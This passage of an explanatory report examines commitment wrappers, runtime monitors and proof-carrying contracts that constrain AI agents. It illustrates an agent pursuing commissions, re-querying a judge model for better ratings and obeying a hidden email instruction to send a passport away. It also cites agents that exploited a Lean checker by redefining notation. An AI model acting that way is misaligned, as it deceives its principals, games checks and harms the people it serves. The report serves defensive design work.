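3. If the check succeeds, the system makes the changes permanent and releases the outbox. Otherwise it discards both.

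Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows that each led to a violation. Stand-ins for existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and *Cordon* stopped all 45.

Once an effect has left the outbox, the system can't take it back. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) uses compensation for steps it can't undo, which for a purchase might mean asking for a refund. A rival that has received A's order may refuse to cancel it, so the system has to check exclusivity before releasing the order. B's payment should stay outside such transactions, because an agent that never finishes its task would hold up the money indefinitely.

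### Who writes the tool description?

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets an agent ask a server what tools it offers and then call them. The server writes this list. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) explains that the agent's software typically passes the whole list to the model, so accepting a server means accepting every tool on it, including any added later. Servers can also label tools as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026, *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*), but a careless or dishonest server can mislabel them.

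Tools also change often. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that developers had modified 32.5% of the tools in its sample by the latest version and withdrawn another 22.1%. According to *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), the MCP registry keeps no version history of tool definitions. Among servers with several versions, 40.6% had changed meaning or destination while keeping the same identifier, and 4.2% had moved to a different host with no mechanism to inform existing users.

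The same call can have a different effect after a tool is updated. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) compares two versions of GitHub's server. If the caller asks for a new code repository without specifying who can see it, version 1.3 makes it public and version 1.4 makes it private. An update to a payment tool could similarly change who pays the bank's fee when the call doesn't specify this. Specifying every argument prevents such surprises, and an explicit request for a private repository worked the same way in both versions of GitHub's server.

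Several protections are available, but each covers only part of the problem.

| Protection | What it establishes | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Signed description | Who wrote the description, and that nobody has altered it since | The code behind the description |
| Pinned version number | Which release the agent's software expects | The behaviour of a remote service under the same number |
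| Pinned fingerprint of the code | Exactly which program runs on the local machine | Any remote service that the program calls |
| List of permitted tools | Which tools the agent can call | What those tools do |

*ETDI* (2025) was an early proposal for signed tool definitions. Metere combines a signed statement about the server with a list of permitted tools, so an agent with access to a mail server can't use a tool that deletes every message. Metere acknowledges that an accepted server can still misbehave within the permitted tools.

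*ProbeID* (2026) measured changes in behaviour by repeating recorded calls to real MCP servers. After a day, 4 of 59 tools gave different results, although no server's version number had changed. Three of the four belonged to a weather service, whose answers should change from day to day, so most tools were stable over that period. But B needs a specific tool to behave correctly on a specific day, and A has a reason to change that tool.

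If A runs the tool server, A's signature on a tool description gives B little assurance. B should ask for the payment tool to be a small program inside the wrapper that calls the bank directly. The attestation that identifies the monitor's code can then cover the tool too.

### The last component before the motor

With A's robot forklifts, an error after the check could injure one of B's fitters. Suppose the monitor approves a speed of 1 metre per second, but A's fleet software, which sits between the monitor and the motor, doubles it to save time. With the same braking power and checking interval as before, the forklift needs 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 metres to stop at the approved speed, but 2 metres at the doubled speed. If the monitor lets it come within 1 metre of a fitter, the forklift will hit him.

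The monitor therefore has to be the last component that can change the command, and the motor must accept commands from nothing else. B still has to trust the motor, the wiring and the brakes. If worn brakes provide only half the expected deceleration, the stopping distance at 2 metres per second rises from 2 metres to 3.

#### The Simplex architecture

Refusing a command may not be enough to stop a moving machine, so the monitor needs something to take over. Lui Sha described a general method, called Simplex, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), and the Perception Simplex system for cars is named after it. In an example Sha has used, a fast but untested program sorts a list and a checker tests the result. If the result is wrong, a slow program that has been proved correct sorts the list instead. The final answer is right however badly the fast program behaves. Crenshaw (2008),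 in a dissertation under Sha, describes Simplex as a way to keep the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

A forklift can't wait for a wrong result and then try again, so the switch has to come earlier. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the three parts needed to control a machine:

- a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network and comes with no guarantee of safety;
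- a simple controller that can bring the machine out of danger;
- a monitor that decides which of them is in charge.

The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Engineers therefore calculate a region of attraction, the set of positions and speeds from which the simple controller is certain to return the machine to a stable state. This region corresponds to the winning region of a shield, and the simple controller corresponds to the wrapper's automatic payment at the last safe moment.

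A second copy of the neural network would be a poor substitute for the simple controller. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that plain redundancy is still vulnerable to design faults the copies share. If one network mistakes a fitter for a shadow, its copy will probably do the same.

Engineers call the wider approach runtime assurance, and *GURU* (2026) cites its use in aircraft flight control and spacecraft. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied it to mobile robots that follow a path. When the region of attraction is small, the monitor intervenes often and the robot makes less use of its high-performance controller. They therefore provided several simple controllers and calculated the safe region for the current conditions while the robot was running. The robot stayed safe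 when they deliberately introduced faults and when the high-performance controller had learned by imitating examples.

In these systems the operator normally wants the fallback to work. But A loses time whenever its forklifts stop, and its technicians can reach the wiring. B could ask for a sealed motor unit that runs only while it receives signed messages from the monitor, with brakes that engage when the messages stop, so that cutting the cable would stop the forklift.

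### Limits on what a tool can do

B doesn't have to trust A's payment tool as much if the bank enforces the important limits. Suppose A puts 10,020 euros, enough for the payment and the fee, into a separate account in the wrapper's custody, and the bank agrees to pay only B from it. A faulty tool can't send the money to anyone else, and a duplicate payment fails because the account is empty, so the worst the tool can do is fail to pay. B has to trust the bank to apply the restriction, but B already depends on the bank to move the money.

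A prepaid account ties up A's cash. If A wants to use one account for everything, the monitor can count each approved payment at the most it could ever cost. Suppose A pays the packaging firm with a single-use card, the card company lets charges exceed the card's limit by 2%, and the fee is at most 20 euros. For a 3,000 euro bill, the monitor reserves

3,000 + 60 + 20 = 3,080 euros.

That would leave 9,920 of the original 13,000 euros, less than the 10,020 needed for B, so the monitor refuses. It would accept a bill of 2,900 euros, because the reservation would be 2,978 and 10,022 would remain. If the card company doesn't confirm a payment, the monitor keeps the reservation, because the charge may still arrive. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* builds its payment ledger on the same principle.

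Some services keep charging until somebody switches them off, so the monitor also has to reserve the cost of stopping them. Let *b* be the bill so far, *r* the highest rate of charge, *p* the time until the next check, *h* the longest time that a shutdown can take, and *L* the spending limit. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* lets the service run until the next check only if

*b* + *r*(*p* + *h*) ≤ *L*.

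Suppose A's agent rents computers for 60 euros an hour with a limit of 500 euros. If the monitor checks the bill every 20 minutes and shutdown takes up to 10 minutes, it must reserve 30 euros. It therefore has to begin the shutdown at the first check that finds a bill above 470 euros.

Limits and reservations keep the money available, but they don't guarantee that the bank will pay. A second prepaid account at another bank would cover an outage but tie up another 10,020 euros. If one transfer in a hundred fails and a day's delay costs B 50 euros, the expected loss is 50 cents per transfer, so B can reasonably accept the risk.

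## Proof-carrying contracts: a wrapper with its assumptions written out

B can price the risk of a bank that fails one transfer in a hundred only if B knows that its payment depends on the bank. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Carlo Ciliberto, Alessandro Rudi and Enrico Tassi, version 0.1, October 2026) describes a commitment wrapper that comes with a list of such dependencies. The wrapper runs an agent's action only if the agent proves that the action keeps the contract. This guarantee rests on seven assumptions and does not require the agent to behave well.

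### The parts of the design

The parties write their contract in a formal language, currently Lean. The contract contains clauses that must hold at every instant and usually a goal, such as a completed job. It also lists the tools the agent may use. Each tool comes with a model that describes everything a call might do to the recorded state, including half-finished stages and outside changes during the call.

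The agent runs inside an "Airlock", a sandbox whose software anyone can read. Both parties use remote attestation to confirm which build is running before they sign, so in principle anybody may host it. The Airlock has custody of whatever the contract places there, such as a passport or money in escrow, and the contract's tools are the agent's only way to reach the world. It works in a loop:

1. It reads the current state and shows the agent the part that the agent may see.
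2. If the agent has requested a call and the proof checker has accepted the accompanying proof, it runs the call.
3. It runs the control step, a routine that the agent can't call. This routine waits, corrects the state or closes the contract.
4. It starts again, until the contract closes.

A separate process checks proofs while the loop runs, so a slow proof doesn't hold up the control step. If the checker rejects a proof, the proposed action doesn't take place. The agent receives the reason for the rejection and can try another proof or another action.

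### A trip for 2,000 euros

The running example in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. Three clauses protect the family:

- Spending commitments never exceed 2,000 euros, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock holds the agency's 300-euro fee in escrow, separately from the travel budget. If the agent proves that it has booked all three nights and that the consulate has granted the visa, the Airlock pays the agency, and the family can't object. If the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass, the control step refunds the family.

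No formula defines a good hotel, so the parties appoint an expert, like the judge of the valves' quality, whose verdict is binding. Here the expert is a language model with a fixed prompt that rates hotels from photos and reviews. The Airlock records each rating and returns the same one if the agent asks again about the same evidence, so the agent can't keep asking until it gets a better answer.

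In an illustrative session, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating twice and gets a 5 both times. It then finds a hotel rated 8 and books the first night for 900 euros. Later, after reading an email with a hidden instruction, it tries to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock blocks both actions because each would have required the agent to prove a false statement, not because it detects the greed or the trick.

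### The obligation

The statement that the agent must prove is called the obligation. Let *v* be what the agent can see and *C*(*s*) mean that state *s* satisfies all the clauses. Let *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) mean that, according to the tool's model, a call with input *i* that starts in state *s* may pass through state *s′*. Leaving aside delays, the obligation requires two things of every active state *s* that looks like *v* to the agent and satisfies *C*(*s*):

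- there is at least one *s′* for which *D*(*i*, *s*, *s′*) holds;
- *C*(*s′*) holds for every such *s′*.

Put simply, the call must be safe from every compliant state that the agent can't rule out, and whatever the call does.

Suppose the agent now wants to book the second night for 1,200 euros. The model of the booking tool allows two outcomes. The ledger stays at 900 euros, or it rises to

900 + 1,200 = 2,100 euros.

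The second outcome violates the budget clause, so the obligation is false and no agent, however capable, can prove it.

Hidden information makes the obligation stricter. If the agent knew only that its existing commitments were between 800 and 1,000 euros, it couldn't book a room for 1,100. The true total would be exactly 2,000, but the agent can't rule out existing commitments of 1,000, which would bring the total to 2,100.

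Requiring at least one outcome prevents the agent from running a call that nobody has modelled. Without this requirement, a call for which the model allows no outcomes would pass, because it would be trivially true that every outcome keeps the clauses. The requirement also controls the escrow, because the model of the settlement tool allows outcomes only when the goal has been reached. The agent therefore has to prove that the goal has been reached before it can collect the 300 euros.

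Control steps continue while the agent writes a proof, so each request specifies how many steps of delay are allowed. The proof must cover every state those steps could lead to. Allowing more steps gives the agent more time but also more to prove.

The paper shows that no safe rule working from the same information can permit more calls than the obligation does. Fixed rules often permit fewer. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep the family within budget, but it would also refuse one night at 900 followed by two at 500, which together cost only 1,900.

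However, the obligation doesn't require the agent to keep the goal achievable. After booking the first night for 900 euros, the agent could book the second for 1,100. That would satisfy every clause but leave no money for the third night. When the contract expired, the family would get back its 300 euros in escrow, but it would have committed 2,000 euros to two nights of a three-night trip.

### Paying B from the control step

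Settlement works in the travel contract because the agency wants the money and will have its agent submit the proof. In the valve contract, A runs the agent and gains nothing by proving that B has delivered. The payment should therefore be part of the control step, which runs whether or not A's agent cooperates.

Whenever the clauses hold, the control step must be able to keep them true. The clause "B has its money within 24 hours of delivery" fails this test, because an unpaid delivery 23 hours old still satisfies it but leaves too little time for the transfer. The clause must require the transfer to be under way within 12 hours of delivery, the limit the shield reached.

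### Seven assumptions

Under assumptions A1 to A4, *Proof-Carrying Contracts* proves that the clauses hold at every instant from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever the agent requests. A5 and A6 extend this result from the Airlock's records to the world. A7 makes the result independent of which agent is running.

**A1. The checker is sound.** If the proof checker, a small part of the monitor, accepts a proof, the statement it proves must be true. B doesn't have to rely only on Lean's developers to vouch for their checker, because independently written checkers can examine the same proof. If the Airlock requires all of them to accept, one sound checker is enough. If every checker has a flaw that lets the same false proof through, the agent could get a forbidden call approved.

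**A2: the models cover reality.** A model of a tool and the services behind it may include outcomes that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. The tool's programmer has to vouch for this, with help from whoever runs the service. Suppose the booking tool retries a lost request and enters it in the ledger twice, an outcome its model omits. The agent correctly proves from the model that 900 + 600 = 1,500 euros is within budget, but the ledger ends up at 2,100.

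**A3** is the assumption that the control step works. This step must start the contract only in a state that satisfies the clauses, and then keep the contract compliant between calls. The first requirement matters because nobody has inspected the accounts and records at signing. Whoever writes the contract supplies a proof, which the Airlock checks once at the start, so neither party has to trust the writer. If A3 failed, the contract could be violated even if the agent did nothing.

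**A4: the loop runs as written.** The Airlock must run exactly the call whose proof it checked, and only once. It must also write the obligation itself, because agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by redefining its notation so that a valid proof established something trivial. The Airlock's programmers can vouch for the code, and attestation can identify the running build, but B also depends on the host and the hardware. The proof assumes almost no gap between operations. An extension allows for short gaps of known length, but if A controls the host, A can pause the Airlock for a day.

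**Assumption A5 (fidelity)** is that the records describe the world accurately when the contract starts and stay accurate while it runs. This depends on sensors and outside services, so banks, hotels and carriers have to vouch for much of it. If the payment provider lets a hotel charge 930 euros against a limit of 900, the ledger can show the budget clause as satisfied even though the family has overspent. Fidelity also depends on what a record means. If it means "the hotel is holding this room" rather than "the hotel confirmed this room", a cancellation makes it false.

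**A6: adequacy.** The contract must be written so that if the records are accurate and satisfy its clauses, the things the parties wanted to protect are safe. For the budget, a computer can check this with arithmetic. But only the parties can judge whether the formal definition of "safe" is what they meant, and the Airlock will enforce the contract even if it isn't.

**A7 (isolation).** The agent must affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs, and it must not influence a call once it has started. This depends on the sandbox, its network connections and how credentials are stored, so the Airlock's provider and host have to vouch for it. An agent with its own copy of the card details could spend money while the control step waits, and the ledger would no longer match the account.

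### Why isolation covers every agent

The isolation lemma shows that A2 and A5 do not depend on the agent, even if a hostile agent tries to interfere with a tool while it runs. We can delete the agent's own steps one at a time from any run of a tool. Under A7, none of those steps changed the world, the records or the running tool, so the other steps could have happened without them. Any situation that can arise during the call with the agent present can therefore also arise without it.

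Engineers can then study each tool together with its bank or hotel, without an agent. If A2 and A5 hold there, they hold for every agent, including one that a rival has hijacked.

The lemma doesn't cover A's staff. If one of A's buyers telephones a rival of B, the framework treats the call as an outside change, like a rise in prices, and the models have to allow for it. If a clause says that A buys valves only from B, such a call can break it at any time. No control step could prevent this, so nobody could prove A3, and the Airlock would reject the contract before it started. If a modeller left the telephone out, the Airlock would accept the contract on a false assumption. A and B would do better with a clause about something the Airlock holds, such as "no payment to another valve maker leaves this account".

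### How custody protects the payment register

To protect a resource from people as well as from the agent, the design relies on custody. Its payment tool keeps a register of instructions, each with a recipient, a spending limit and an identifier. The custody proposition has two conditions:

1. Only the payment tool changes the register. It adds each instruction once, and nobody edits or removes an entry.
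2. Only the payment tool submits instructions to the payment provider, and it registers each one first. Nobody else can submit an instruction or change its terms.

If both hold, the register always contains every instruction the provider could act on. The order of the steps matters because the provider may charge the account before its confirmation arrives. Suppose the Airlock crashes halfway through a booking for 600 euros. If it registered the instruction before sending it, at worst the ledger counts 600 euros that nobody ever charges. If it sent the instruction first, the hotel could charge 600 euros that the ledger doesn't contain, and the agent could spend the same money again.

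The budget follows from a chain of inequalities. For each instruction,

amount charged ≤ limit issued ≤ amount registered.

Custody supports the second inequality, while the first depends on the provider enforcing its limits. Across all instructions, the total charged is at most the total registered, and the budget clause keeps the registered total at or below 2,000 euros. This protection continues after the contract closes, even if the Airlock isn't running. A hotel may charge its 900 euros one week later, but the register has already counted them.

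A copy of the bank key in A's drawer would violate the second condition, and the proposition would no longer apply.

### The assurance tree

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* arranges its argument as a tree, which safety engineers call an assurance case. The top claim is that the contract protects the parties in the world. The assumptions below it each branch into narrower conditions. Fidelity, for example, branches into who can change the records, what a service may report, what the service must keep doing afterwards, and what each record means.

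The parties then mark how they deal with each condition. They can prove it, make somebody responsible for it, reduce the risk that it fails, or accept that risk. Part of the tree for the valve contract might look like this.

| Condition | Treatment | Who is involved |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool registers each instruction before sending it | Proof | The programmer supplies it, and anyone can check it |
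| The bank accepts instructions only from the wrapper | Assigned responsibility | The bank |
| The carrier's delivery reports are true | Mitigation, through a second report | The carrier, A and B |
| The clauses cover everything the firms care about | Accepted risk | A and B |

Branches can be reused. A payment tool and a booking tool may each come with a branch, and a contract that needs both tools can join the branches if neither tool causes changes that the other's branch rules out. For instance, a hotel may charge for an earlier booking while the agent is sending the passport, so the payment branch must allow for charges then. If the bank later changes who may submit payments, the tree shows which contracts relied on the old policy.

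Making somebody responsible for a condition doesn't make it true. The researchers distinguish a promise to answer for a failure, which settles who bears the loss, from evidence that the failure won't happen. B should also check who is named as responsible for each condition, because if A hosts the Airlock and answers for A4 and A7, B has only replaced one promise from A with another.

### Untested in use

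The theorems are conditional, and nobody has yet reported how the design performs on real tasks. The researchers have published code and a Lean version of their proofs, but they leave practical evaluation to later work. They want it to measure whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take, what the whole system costs, and how many tasks are completed and calls rejected. The current version covers one agent under one contract.

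The most obvious drawback is the need for proofs. No general procedure can decide every obligation that the language can express, and a request expires if its proof takes too long. In the travel session, Lean's standard automation handles the proofs in a line or two, since they involve only small sums and short lists. Most of the proofs for the valve contract are just as easy. The agent might struggle with the proof for the schedule of 40 bills, but it can hand that proof to a specialised proving system.

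The guarantees also don't cover completion. If a contract has a deadline, settlement or termination will begin by then, but the bank may still fail to complete the transfer.

Badly chosen clauses may be the hardest problem. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the agent could satisfy it with a useless trip. The travel contract has a similar gap. Its formal goal requires a visa and a hotel on each of three nights, so hotels in three different cities would satisfy it unless the expert's prompt covers location. The agency can also book the most expensive hotels that score 7, or the ones that pay it a commission. A hotel might write its description to get a higher score from the expert.

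An agent with its own interests will look for such gaps. The researchers suggest that a second AI system could look for them first. It would draft the clauses, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy every clause but nobody wants. They also advise testing an expert on borderline and hostile examples before appointing it. The researchers have not tested these proposals.

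### Two designs that check rules instead of proofs

Most formal monitors for agents use a fixed rule to decide whether a call may run. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) proposes one for agents that test computer systems for weaknesses. These agents must attack the client's website and leave everyone else's alone. Each effect, such as a web request, must pass five checks: its target is in scope, its type is on the allowed list, its type is not on the forbidden list, it fits the remaining budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an approved recipient.

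In the paper's example, the agent may send up to 10,000 read-only requests to one company's subdomains. When a page on an approved site redirects the agent to a similarly named domain, the monitor blocks the redirect.

David and colleagues prove in Lean that, whatever the agent attempts, the sequence of effects the monitor allows satisfies the contract. The theorem applies to a real system only if every effect is correctly described to the monitor before it happens. They state this assumption and leave it to whoever deploys the system to ensure that it holds. For instance, a monitor in the operating system's kernel can't distinguish read-only web requests from other kinds if the traffic is encrypted. Their core language also has no time windows, so it can't express an exclusivity commitment that ends on 31 March.

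*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, which can take more of the past into account. It keeps a graph of messages, tool calls and results, with a link wherever one may have influenced another. The policy is a set of rules written in Datalog, a database query language. One rule blocks an email to an outsider if both untrusted text and secret data may have influenced it, however many steps ago. A and B could write the exclusivity as a similar rule that blocks valve orders to other firms unless the graph contains a signed quote from B above 50 euros.

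FORGE guarantees that an action never runs if the policy denies it. This guarantee holds only if FORGE intercepts every relevant action and gives the policy true facts. The policy's author is responsible for making sure it prevents harm. A language model can translate ordinary instructions into Datalog, but Palumbo and colleagues point out that the translation carries no guarantee.

FORGE has the advantage of test results. On AgentDojo, with an agent whose prompt already repeated the user's instructions, it cut the attack success rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. But it also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack, from 83.7% to 62.5%. In customer service tests, the success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% for retail tasks. A typical FORGE decision took less than a millisecond.

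| | *Proof-Carrying Contracts* | David and colleagues | Palumbo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What lets a call run | A proof that every modelled outcome keeps the clauses | Five tests on the effect | The policy allows it and no rule denies it |
| What the guarantee covers | The clauses at every instant, and the world if A5 and A6 hold | The sequence of effects that the monitor lets through | Actions that the policy denies |
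| Main assumptions | A1 to A7 | The monitor is correct and receives every effect, correctly described | FORGE intercepts every action and supplies true facts |
| Payment duties | Escrow, settlement and a control step | None | None |
| Tests of effectiveness | None yet | None | Four sets of experiments and two case studies |

The first design lists more assumptions because its guarantees extend further, not because it is weaker. A false delivery report would also produce wrong results in FORGE, and a badly chosen scope would undermine the guarantee that David and colleagues prove. Those two guarantees cover only the rules and the recorded events.

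A proof adds little to enforcing the exclusivity, because any of these monitors could compare an order's recipient with B's name. Proofs become useful when a call has uncertain effects, as with payments that may incur fees. The other two designs also leave the agent's operator or user in control of the rules, and in the valve contract that is A. B would need A to give up that control, and would also need a separate arrangement for its 10,000 euros.

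## What the counterparty has to accept

Suppose A agrees to give up control of the rules. The wrapper then runs as a confidential virtual machine in an independent data centre, and it alone holds A's login for the ordering portal and the key to the account A uses to buy valves. B no longer has to trust A's administrator, but it now depends on a chip maker, a hosting company, a bank and several others. B should know who they are before it spends 30,000 euros on tooling.

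### The trusted base, clause by clause

The table begins with a prohibition under which A orders valves only from B, with no exception and no end date. Each of the other rows lists only what its clause adds.

| Clause | Component | Why B needs it | Who controls it | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | Monitor, with its rules and its list of what counts as a valve | It decides which orders go out | The programmer, while A and B approve the rules | Nothing, though a proof settles most doubts about the code |
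| | Operating system under the monitor | A bug in it could let somebody rewrite the monitor | Its developers | An enclave that protects only the monitor's own program |
| | Processor | It isolates the monitor and attests to its code | The chip maker | A host that B trusts without attestation |
| | Data centre | It keeps A away from the memory | The hosting company | Sealed hardware |
| | Portal and bank | They must refuse A a second login or key | Those two firms | A deposit in place of custody |
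| Price exception | B's signing key | A thief could use it to sign a false high quote | B | Dropping the exception |
| | Mailbox for requests and replies | It shows whether B answered in time | An independent operator | Dropping the rule about silence |
| End date | Time service | It tells the monitor when 31 March has passed | Its operator | A release that B signs, though A would then depend on B |
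| Payment | Delivery report | It starts the 24 hours | The carrier, if A and B disagree | A's signed receipt, if A gives one |
| | Remote counter | It stops A from restoring records from before the delivery | Its operator | A bank that pays B on a fixed date unless the wrapper objects |
| | Running machine and network | The wrapper has to be working when payment is due | The hosting company and network operators | The same arrangement with the bank |
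| | Payment tool | It turns the approval into a request to the bank | The programmer | The same arrangement with the bank |
| | Estimate of the transfer time | It determines the last safe moment to pay | A and B | Paying as soon as the delivery report arrives |
| | Bank transfer | It moves the money | The bank | Nothing, though a second bank would cover an outage |

The prohibition alone needs five components. The price exception adds two and the end date adds one. The payment adds six because the wrapper has to detect an event, keep running and get money to B.

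The count depends on how finely B divides the base; the portal and the bank, for example, could have separate rows. A promise to pay only for valves "of adequate quality" would add about six components: the laboratory, the inspector who takes the photographs, the judge model, its prompt, the company that runs it and the engineer who hears appeals. B could remove all six payment rows by asking for payment before delivery, but A would then have to trust B to deliver.

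The table could be the start of an assurance tree. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that the parties also agree before signing on what happens if one of the remaining assumptions fails.

### From a count to a decision

Suppose each component holds with probability 0.95 and the failures are independent. The chance that *n* components all hold is then 0.95^*n*.

| Contract | Components | Chance that all hold |
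|---|---|---|
| Bare prohibition | 5 | 0.77 |
| With the price exception and end date | 8 | 0.66 |
| With the payment as well | 14 | 0.49 |
| With the quality clause as well | 20 | 0.36 |

The last figure is below B's threshold of 0.375, so twenty components that are each 95% reliable could make the contract a bad investment. But nobody has measured the 0.95, and the calculation is too pessimistic about the wrapper in several ways.

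It treats every failure as a total loss for B. B's 80,000 euros depend on the exclusivity, which needs eight of the components. A failure in the other twelve puts only the 10,000 euro payment at risk. If B counts only those eight, its expected profit is 80,000 × 0.66 − 30,000 = 22,800 euros, excluding any value from the payment.

The failures also share causes. The same hosting company guards the machine and keeps it running, the same bank refuses the second key and makes the transfer, and the same programmer may have written both the monitor and the payment tool. If the twenty components depend on ten parties, and all the components that depend on a party fail together, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.95^10, or 0.60. This helps B because one failure is enough to break the contract and further failures at the same time matter little, but shared causes hurt B wherever it relies on a backup.

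Finally, A may keep its promise even if the wrapper fails. Let *q* be the chance that the wrapper holds and *r* the chance that A complies without it. The chance that A keeps the promise is

*p* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*.

With *q* = 0.36 and *r* = 0.3, *p* is 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.3 = 0.55, so B should invest. The wrapper only has to raise B's estimate from 0.3 to 0.375. A *q* of 0.11 is enough for that, and a wrapper with 43 components at 0.95 each would still reach it.

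In this formula, *q* has to be the chance that the wrapper would hold if A tried to break the promise. If B takes *q* from a record of actual failures, it should use a lower *r*, because A causes some of those failures when it wants to cheat. B should also set a different standard for the promise that A's forklifts will never hit its fitters. For twenty independent components to reach even 0.99 together, each would have to hold with probability 0.9995.

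### A base that both sides accept

A has to accept the base too. The wrapper holds the key to A's account, and a false delivery report would cost A 10,000 euros. A would be foolish to use a data centre that belongs to B's parent company, even though it would protect B well. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* suggests that a third party whom both sides trust could run the wrapper.

There may be no party that both sides trust, for example if A and B are in rival countries and each suspects the other's chip makers of building in a back door. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) raises this problem for checks between the United States and China. It also says that the makers of most high-performance chips appear to neglect important security practices, such as having leading outside experts attack the design. Replacing AI chips that have flawed security features could involve millions of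 expensive units.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers a data centre that both sides trust, perhaps in a neutral country. Each side would need confidence that none of the many firms in the supply chain, such as Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel, had introduced a vulnerability. According to the paper, it is unclear what would provide this confidence, and gaining it might take years of collaboration. But several layers of ordinary security might be enough even if the chips are insecure.

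Those proposals concern chips for large AI models. The valve monitor only compares a few fields, so A and B could use a processor with a published design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions open-source processors as a precedent but notes that they are far slower than the best AI hardware. That wouldn't matter for valves. Both firms would still have to trust the factory to build the published design.

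They also have to agree on who may change the monitor later. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the sealed devices described earlier to agreements between states. It proposes that the devices accept new firmware or rules only if all participants, or a large fraction of them, have signed. If A and B must both sign, A can't weaken the monitor alone, but it can block the repair of a flaw that it is exploiting. Allowing a majority to decide would require a third signatory.

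### Two monitors in series

A and B could instead choose one monitor each and connect them in series, so that an order goes out only if both approve it. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of forbidden orders. If the misses are independent, both miss

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

If both monitors use the same product list, and it omits "flow control fittings", they miss the same orders and the second monitor adds nothing. In a less extreme case, suppose a shared flaw makes both monitors miss the same 2% of forbidden orders, and their other misses are independent. About 2.7% of forbidden orders then get past both monitors.

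To rely on the prohibition, B has to trust only the monitor it chose, because A's monitor can add refusals but can't overrule one. The two monitors can run on chips from different makers in different countries, so B doesn't have to trust A's chip maker. Similarly, A is safe from an unauthorised payment as long as its own monitor works.

The payment clause fares worse, because both monitors must act. If each is 90% reliable, B gets paid with probability

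0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

A's monitor may also refuse on purpose, since A chose it.

Multi-signature custody generalises this arrangement. Several parties each hold a key to the account, and the bank acts only when a set number of them have signed. This also avoids putting a complete key on one machine, where an intruder could use it alone. The table assumes that each monitor wrongly signs 10% of forbidden orders, correctly signs 90% of due payments, and fails independently of the others.

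| Signatures required | Forbidden orders that go out | Due payments that go out |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 10% | 90% |
| Both of two | 1% | 81% |
| Either of two | 19% | 99% |
| Any two of three | 2.8% | 97.2% |

Letting any two of three monitors act together works well for both kinds of commitment, and B's monitor and the third can pay even if A's does not approve. But the third operator can side with either firm, so A and B would need to find an outsider they both trust.

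They could also vary the number of required signatures by action, requiring both for a valve order but accepting either one for the payment to B. A would then bear the risk that B's monitor pays for valves that never arrived. A prepaid account limits that loss to 10,020 euros, and an idempotency key stops the two monitors from paying twice.

### Where B's trust should rest

A wrapper is only one reason for B to trust A. *Trust Without Trusting* (2026) cites a taxonomy by Hu and Rong with six kinds of trust between agents: brief, claim, proof, stake, reputation and constraint. A commitment wrapper relies mainly on constraint, but also on proof that the right program is running. Researchers disagree about how much B can rely on it compared with the alternatives.

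#### Narrow wrappers

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* makes a strong case for building wrappers with small, explicit trusted bases. Compensation can't undo every harm, and a legal duty doesn't by itself give an AI agent a reason to comply, so some agreements need a mechanism that prevents a breach. The parties can also keep the mechanism when the agent changes and reuse its tools in other contracts. The paper suggests that now is a good time to start, because the industry is standardising how agents use tools and make payments, and AI is making formal specifications and proofs easier to write.

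The payment clause supports their case because the wrapper can hold the money, the bank can restrict where it goes, and B can name every component it relies on.

The exclusivity clause is less suited to a wrapper. To cover every way of buying valves, the wrapper would have to control all of A's accounts and its buyers' telephones, and A would never agree to that. Even so, custody raised B's estimate from 0.37 to 0.72 in the earlier example, which took it past B's threshold of 0.375, so a wrapper that covers only part of the promise can be worth building.

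#### Law, reputation and deposits

A court can consider facts that no monitor observes, such as what was said in a telephone call or what is on A's shelves. It can also decide what the parties meant by "valves", and its judgment binds the whole firm. Any promise worth 80,000 euros is likely to involve people and goods beyond the wrapper's reach, which is a good reason to leave such promises to older institutions such as courts.

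Several works support parts of this position, though none rejects commitment devices outright. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends developing norms and institutions, including reputation systems and liability rules, that build trust without devices people might misuse. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes linking agents to a legally responsible person or company, so that those who deal with the agents have recourse. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls trust and reputation the foundation of scalable delegation.

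**Law** can be enough for B if suing is cheap and effective. Suppose B puts *p* at 0.3, a lawsuit costs 10,000 euros, and B has a 0.4 chance of recovering the full 80,000. B's expected profit is

0.3 × 80,000 + 0.7 × (0.4 × 80,000 − 10,000) − 30,000 = 9,400 euros.

If A is in a country where B's chance of recovery is only 0.15, B expects to lose 4,600 euros and should decline. This estimate leaves out delays and the chance that the threat of a lawsuit keeps A honest.

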